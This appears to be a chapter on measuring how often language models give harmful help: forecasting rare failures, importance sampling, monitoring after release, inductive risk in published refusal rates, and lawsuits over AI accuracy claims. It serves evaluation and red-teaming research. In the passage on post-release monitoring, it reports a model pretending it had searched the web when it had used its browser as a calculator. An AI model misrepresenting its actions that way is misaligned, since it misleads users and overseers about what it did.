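A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how likely a prompt is to get harmful help. A prompt that gets it once in 2,000 runs and one that gets it once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these probabilities and use the highest ones to predict what will happen with many more prompts, whereas SABER, described earlier, predicts the effect of more attempts at the same prompts.

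It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts, say 1,000, and measure the probability p of the harmful output for each.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The failure probability would then be about 0.2 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5 percent for the worst in a million. A test that ran 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

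Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among as many as 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some predictions were very far off. A developer could use such predictions as a warning that trouble is likely at a larger scale, but they are too imprecise to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

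The predictions extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample and relied on the assumption that later prompts would come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who changes tactics breaks that assumption.

For most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other wordings of the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful response by *importance sampling*. They draw responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. If a harmful response has a probability of 50 percent in the less safe version and 0.01 percent in the original, it counts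 as 0.0002 of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching results.

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With 10,000 ordinary random responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one response graded harmful. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 could produce a figure of 63 percent even if every response were safe. But the figure for Olmo 3 7B was only 17.9 percent, so false alarms probably explain little of Llama's result unless they are much more common with its responses.

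Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a failure by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a topic. Angell and colleagues also checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary responses per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on proprietary models.

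Testers can also sample the prompts most likely to cause failures more often, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes ten million randomly chosen runs. But failures often cluster. In one family of school mathematics problems, 82 percent of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned where errors occurred and sampled there more often, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They could calculate the correction because they had generated every problem from a template and knew how probable each one was, but nobody has a comparable list of harmful requests and their probabilities.

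In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, six steps lead to a one-in-a-million event. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of severe cases of overlong responses. Levels are easy to set for response length because it rises gradually, but a refusal may give no sign of how close the model came to helping. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often such cases occur in real use.

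### Evidence after release

Users supply far more trials than any tester can. A developer whose model receives 10,000 harmful requests a day will see three million in 300 days. If the model helps with none of them, this supports a claim that its failure rate is at most one in a million for that mix of requests. Collecting the same evidence for weapons requests would take 300 years at the rate assumed at the start, 10,000 a *year*.

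Missed failures raise the number of requests needed, as they do in a refusal test. If the monitoring catches only 80 percent of failures, the developer needs about 3.7 million requests without a confirmed failure.

Monitoring can also check forecasts made before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions from OpenAI's replay method, described earlier, with real ChatGPT traffic after release. Most of the predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but monitoring after release showed a rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

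Even the replays are likely to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 percent). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in the methods above, but this won't help if a new tool or ability creates risks that were absent from old conversations.

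Frequent releases also limit how long each version is monitored. The study covers four models released within about eight months, so a year of monitoring without a failure will often span several models. Treating that year as evidence about the latest model requires judging how similar the models are, just as taking a prior from an older version does.

A developer can limit the damage from rare failures by releasing a model in small stages, which makes it possible to stop sooner if something goes wrong. With a uniform prior, a million requests without a failure give a 91 percent chance that the next 100,000 will also have none, but only a 50 percent chance for the next million.

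If a single failure would be catastrophic, developers should not wait for one before acting. Jones and colleagues propose monitoring the highest probability of harmful output among the prompts received so far, and using its growth to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand within a few weeks, the developer has a reason to intervene even though every response so far has been harmless.

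## What a developer can assert

Testing gives a developer a probability that the failure rate θ is at most 0.01. Before publishing "our model refuses at least 99 percent of harmful requests", the developer still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to state the claim as a fact.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone can't settle whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or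 rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

Hempel took a similar view in *Science and Human Values* (1960). A hypothesis can be true or false, and a scientist can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. To choose a rule for accepting hypotheses, someone has to decide how good or bad each outcome is. Hempel thought that in pure research the relevant values were those of knowledge itself, such as how reliable and wide-ranging the resulting theories are. But people rely on a refusal rate for practical decisions, such as whether to give a model to their customers or their children.

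The four outcomes lead to a simple rule. Suppose that publishing a false claim costs C and withholding a true one costs D, each compared with making the right decision. Publishing then has the lower expected cost if the probability of the claim is above

C / (C + D)

The next table applies this to a 99 percent claim with a uniform prior.

| Cost of publishing a false claim, compared with withholding a true one | Probability the claim needs | Clean trials needed |
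|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 68 |
| 9 times as high | 90% | 229 |
| 19 times as high | 95% | 298 |
| 99 times as high | 99% | 458 |
| 999 times as high | 99.9% | 687 |

The usual 95 percent level therefore suits someone who considers a false claim 19 times as bad as a withheld true one. Someone who considers it 999 times as bad needs a test only slightly more than twice as long. For the most dangerous requests, most of the extra testing comes from setting the failure-rate limit below 1 percent.

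The ratio also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A developer might lose a sale by withholding a true claim but suffer only some embarrassment from publishing a false one, which mostly harms users. If it counts only its own losses, it could reasonably publish after 68 clean trials, when the claim is as likely to be false as true. On Rudner's view, it should count the harm to users too.

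Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that people may rely on the same hypothesis but face very different consequences if it is wrong. A doctor who gives a vaccine to children needs more assurance that it is safe than a vet who gives it to animals, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis suits both.

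Users of a model may need different levels of certainty. After 298 trials without a failure, a company that wants a drafting tool for its own staff may be satisfied with a 95 percent probability that the claim is true, while a school may want 99 percent. If the developer publishes only "the test supports our claim", neither can apply its own standard. A developer following Jeffrey would publish the probability or, better still, the counts, so that readers could also use their own priors.

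Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. But Rudner's point still applies to a refusal test, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before any numbers can be reported. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face inductive risk when they label borderline data. Her example was pathologists who disagreed about tumors in rats exposed to dioxin. Anthropic made the same kind of choice when it graded responses conservatively.

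Jeffrey's advice is a good guide to reporting test results, but a developer can't follow it completely, because deciding whether to release a model requires a threshold. If the developer also publishes the counts, readers can check whether they would have set the same threshold.

### A thousand acceptable predictions

Even a very high threshold for accepting statements leads to the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. Anyone who accepts statements with a probability of at least 99 percent will accept "this ticket will lose" for every ticket. Together, those statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

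Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful requests with probability 0.999, independently. For each request, a developer can acceptably assert "The model will refuse this one." But the chance that the model refuses all 1,000 is only 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Raising the threshold for assertion to 99.99 percent doesn't prevent the same problem with more requests. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 requests meets that threshold, but it still has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 100,000 requests.

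Kyburg resolved the paradox by giving up the principle that anyone who accepts several statements must also accept all of them together. On Jeffrey's view the paradox doesn't arise, because people don't accept statements at all. A developer can avoid it more simply by stating the rate. "The model fails about once in 1,000 requests" makes clear that some failures will probably occur, which a long list of confident predictions would hide.

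The paradox also affects documents that contain many claims. If a system card has 100 bounds, each with a 95 percent probability of being true, about five are probably false. If the bounds are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 0.6 percent. A reader can therefore have good reason to rely on any one bound without having reason to think they are all true.

### Four statements of different strength

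A developer can present the same test result as a modest report or a sweeping promise. Claude Fable 5's score of 99.33 percent on Anthropic's 300 harmful election requests is a useful example because the number of prompts is public. If each prompt ran once, as assumed in the table, the score means two failures in 300.

| Kind of statement | The election result in that form | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
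| Count in a described test | "Through the API, Fable 5 gave harmful help with 2 of 300 election requests modeled on real use." | A complete count and a description of the prompts, settings and grader |
| Bound for requests of that kind | "Fable 5 responds harmlessly to at least 97.9 percent of requests like these through the API, at the 95 percent level." | Prompts drawn at random from a described pool, and allowances for repeated prompts and grading errors |
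| Bound for real use | "At least X percent of the harmful election requests that people send to Fable 5 get a harmless response." | A random sample of real requests to the current version, with its usual safeguards |
| General statement | "Fable 5 refuses to help with election manipulation." | No finite test is enough if the statement means "always" |

A test by itself can establish only the count of refusals, and only if the developer reports every run. Reporting "99.33 percent" alone does not adequately describe that count, because it omits the number of prompts and the setting.

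Two failures in 300 prompts are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2.1 percent, so the lower bound on the refusal rate is 97.9 percent, noticeably below the published score. Anthropic could raise the bound by running more prompts from the same source.

The table has an X for real use because the election test can't supply that number. Prompts modeled on real requests may be easier or harder than the requests themselves. If Anthropic drew 1,000 harmful election requests at random from real traffic and confirmed two failures, it could replace X with 99.4 for that period and system version.

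"Fable 5 refuses to help with election manipulation" can mean that the model always refuses or that it generally does. The two failures already refute the first claim. The second may be true, but readers can't tell from it whether the exceptions are one in 100 or one in a million. A developer that wants to use the sentence should put the count next to it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI report different parts of the necessary information. The table compares Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 on harmful requests with OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

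| | Anthropic, harmful requests | OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Not given with the results | Not given in the description |
| Uncertainty | A "±" with no definition | 95 percent confidence intervals |
| Prompts | Policy areas and languages | Written by attacking models, half by one that OpenAI kept out of training |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off |
| Grader's error rates | Not given | Not given in the description |

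OpenAI's labeled intervals are more useful than Anthropic's undefined margin because a reader can estimate the number of trials from the intervals without guessing what they mean. Anthropic gives the number of prompts for its election and coding tests, and OpenAI gives the exact number of Codex tasks it replayed, so publishing the remaining counts would presumably not be difficult. Kaur's search of nine public documents showed that the problem of missing counts isn't limited to these two companies.

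OpenAI also handles repeated attempts well in one test. Attacking models probe Astra over several messages, and OpenAI reports Astra's success rate for different numbers of attempts. With ten attempts, for example, Astra succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all ten. Readers worried about persistent attackers don't have to estimate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for single attempts.

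Other figures in the card are harder to interpret because the text gives no trial counts or intervals for them. OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection through third-party material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. Astra scored 99.99 percent on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI would need almost 30,000 trials without a failure to support "at least 99.99 percent" as a bound.

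Most people will read a summary rather than the card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give either model's refusal rate. "Significantly" could mean that the difference is large or that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and neither implies the other. The overview also mentions Astra's better result in the replay of Codex tasks. The card's paragraph on that result ends with a warning about the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces, which the overview omits.

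### The case for the developers

Developers have reasonable replies to some of these complaints. One is that they design many of the tests to compare models, so the exact percentage matters less. OpenAI describes the scores for earlier models as a guide to relative performance, and warns against comparing them with scores in older cards because policies, graders and data sets change.

A comparison between two models can be convincing even when the test is too small to show that the new one refuses at least 99 percent of the time. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 prompts to an old model and a new one. Both fail on five prompts, only the old model fails on another ten, and only the new model fails on another two. Only the 12 prompts on which they differ help show which is safer. If the two were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about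 4 percent of the time. The test is therefore fairly good evidence of an improvement, and the developer can say the new model is safer than the last. But the developer can't claim a refusal rate of at least 99 percent, because the new model failed seven times and a test of 1,000 trials supports that claim only with four failures or fewer.

Another reply is that hard prompts make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI introduced harder tests partly because models had come close to the maximum score on the old ones, so a lower percentage on a new test may only mean that the prompts are harder. If ordinary requests are easier, as most of them probably are, a 99 percent score on a hard set is strong evidence of a higher rate in ordinary use. With a 90 percent score on the hard set, the rate in ordinary use could be 99.9 percent or 95 percent. Publishing the 90 percent with a warning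 is honest, but it doesn't tell readers the rate in ordinary use, which is the figure they want.

Developers also say they test models without the filters and monitoring used in production. OpenAI does this to check the model's own behavior, and says its additional safeguards make harmful help much harder to obtain. The published failure rate therefore probably overstates the rate for real users, which is a safer error than understating it. But a developer can claim a particular rate for the whole system only after testing the model with those safeguards in place.

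The strongest reason for secrecy is that attackers can study published prompts and later models may train on them. A good score then no longer shows how a model handles unfamiliar requests. This justifies withholding the prompts, but not the number of prompts, the definition of "±" or the grader's error rates, which don't reveal the prompts' content. An outside auditor can also inspect the prompts in confidence and publish a verdict.

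### Two advertised rates

American regulators have already dealt with numerical claims about AI, though not about refusals. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024), an investigation found the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

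To support that rate at the 95 percent level, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucination, or about 474,000 and find one. If a clinician takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's records, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If clinicians miss a fifth of the severe errors, they would have to check about 374,000 summaries and find none.

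Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces's software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, these could include up to 54 severe hallucinations. But only the summaries that somebody checked are evidence about the true rate. The rate also depends heavily on how "severe" is defined, because a narrower definition gives a lower rate for the same output.

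The settlement addresses this second problem more directly than the first. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that whenever Pieces advertises such a measurement in the next five years, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. WilmerHale mentions no minimum number of checked summaries. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the evidence was good enough. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the agreement involved no financial penalty.

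In the other case, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found only 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC also alleged in its complaint that the company had trained or adapted the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively. Even if the 98 percent figure was right for student essays, it could have misled someone checking blog posts.

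Very few trials are enough to expose an error that large. If the tool really classified 98 percent of general texts correctly, the chance of getting 11 or fewer right out of 20 would be less than one in ten billion. Distinguishing a 99 percent refusal rate from a 98.5 percent one takes far more trials.

Under the final order, Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its detection tools only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. In its announcement, the FTC did not specify a sample size or confidence level for the evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), wrote that the standards for such evidence were still developing and would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

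Under the timing requirement, a developer could not publish a refusal rate of "at least 99 percent" after 100 clean trials and run the other 199 later. American consumer law also generally judges an advertisement by how a reasonable customer would understand it. If customers take "refuses 99 percent of harmful requests" as a promise about real use, a count from one test may not support it. It is less clear whether a court would treat a figure deep in a technical system card like one in an advertisement.

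### The lawsuits of 2026

More recent cases target broad assurances of safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe. Its marketing section quotes promotional statements and advertisements for teenagers, farmers and small businesses, but no refusal rate. Arkansas and seven other states also sued OpenAI in October. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while knowing about serious risks, and seeks $10,000 per violation. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages.

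These suits concern general statements rather than rates. The states can point to individual cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged self-harm or helped someone plan violence. Even if every allegation is true, the cases don't show how often such failures happen. Those cases could still undermine a general promise of safety, especially if OpenAI knew about them when it made the promise.

The FTC may look at more specific claims. On September 30, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and documents about security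 incidents and safeguards. Comparing the marketing materials with the other documents would show whether what the companies told customers matched what they knew from their own tests.

### Official guidance on statistics

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign it commit to rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a refusal test, internal validity means the measured rate is right for the test itself, without errors from the grader or a faulty setup. External validity means the rate also holds outside the test, and reproducibility means other testers can get the same result. The code is voluntary and does not specify how many trials a claimed refusal rate needs.

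The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more detailed statistical advice in AI 800-3, a 2026 publication introduced in its *New Report*. NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance, and misstate uncertainty. AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and require separate calculations. For refusals, this is the difference between rerunning the same 100 prompts and trying new ones. NIST also recommends a type of hierarchical model that can quantify uncertainty more precisely, if the tester specifies it correctly.

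A companion document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers the practical side of running tests. In it, NIST asked for comments on a draft by March 31, 2026, and described adoption as voluntary. Neither publication legally requires developers who advertise a rate to follow its advice.

Guidance specific to refusal rates is still scarce. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July. It excludes both adversarial tests of safeguards, including automated refusal testing, and the interpretation of results.
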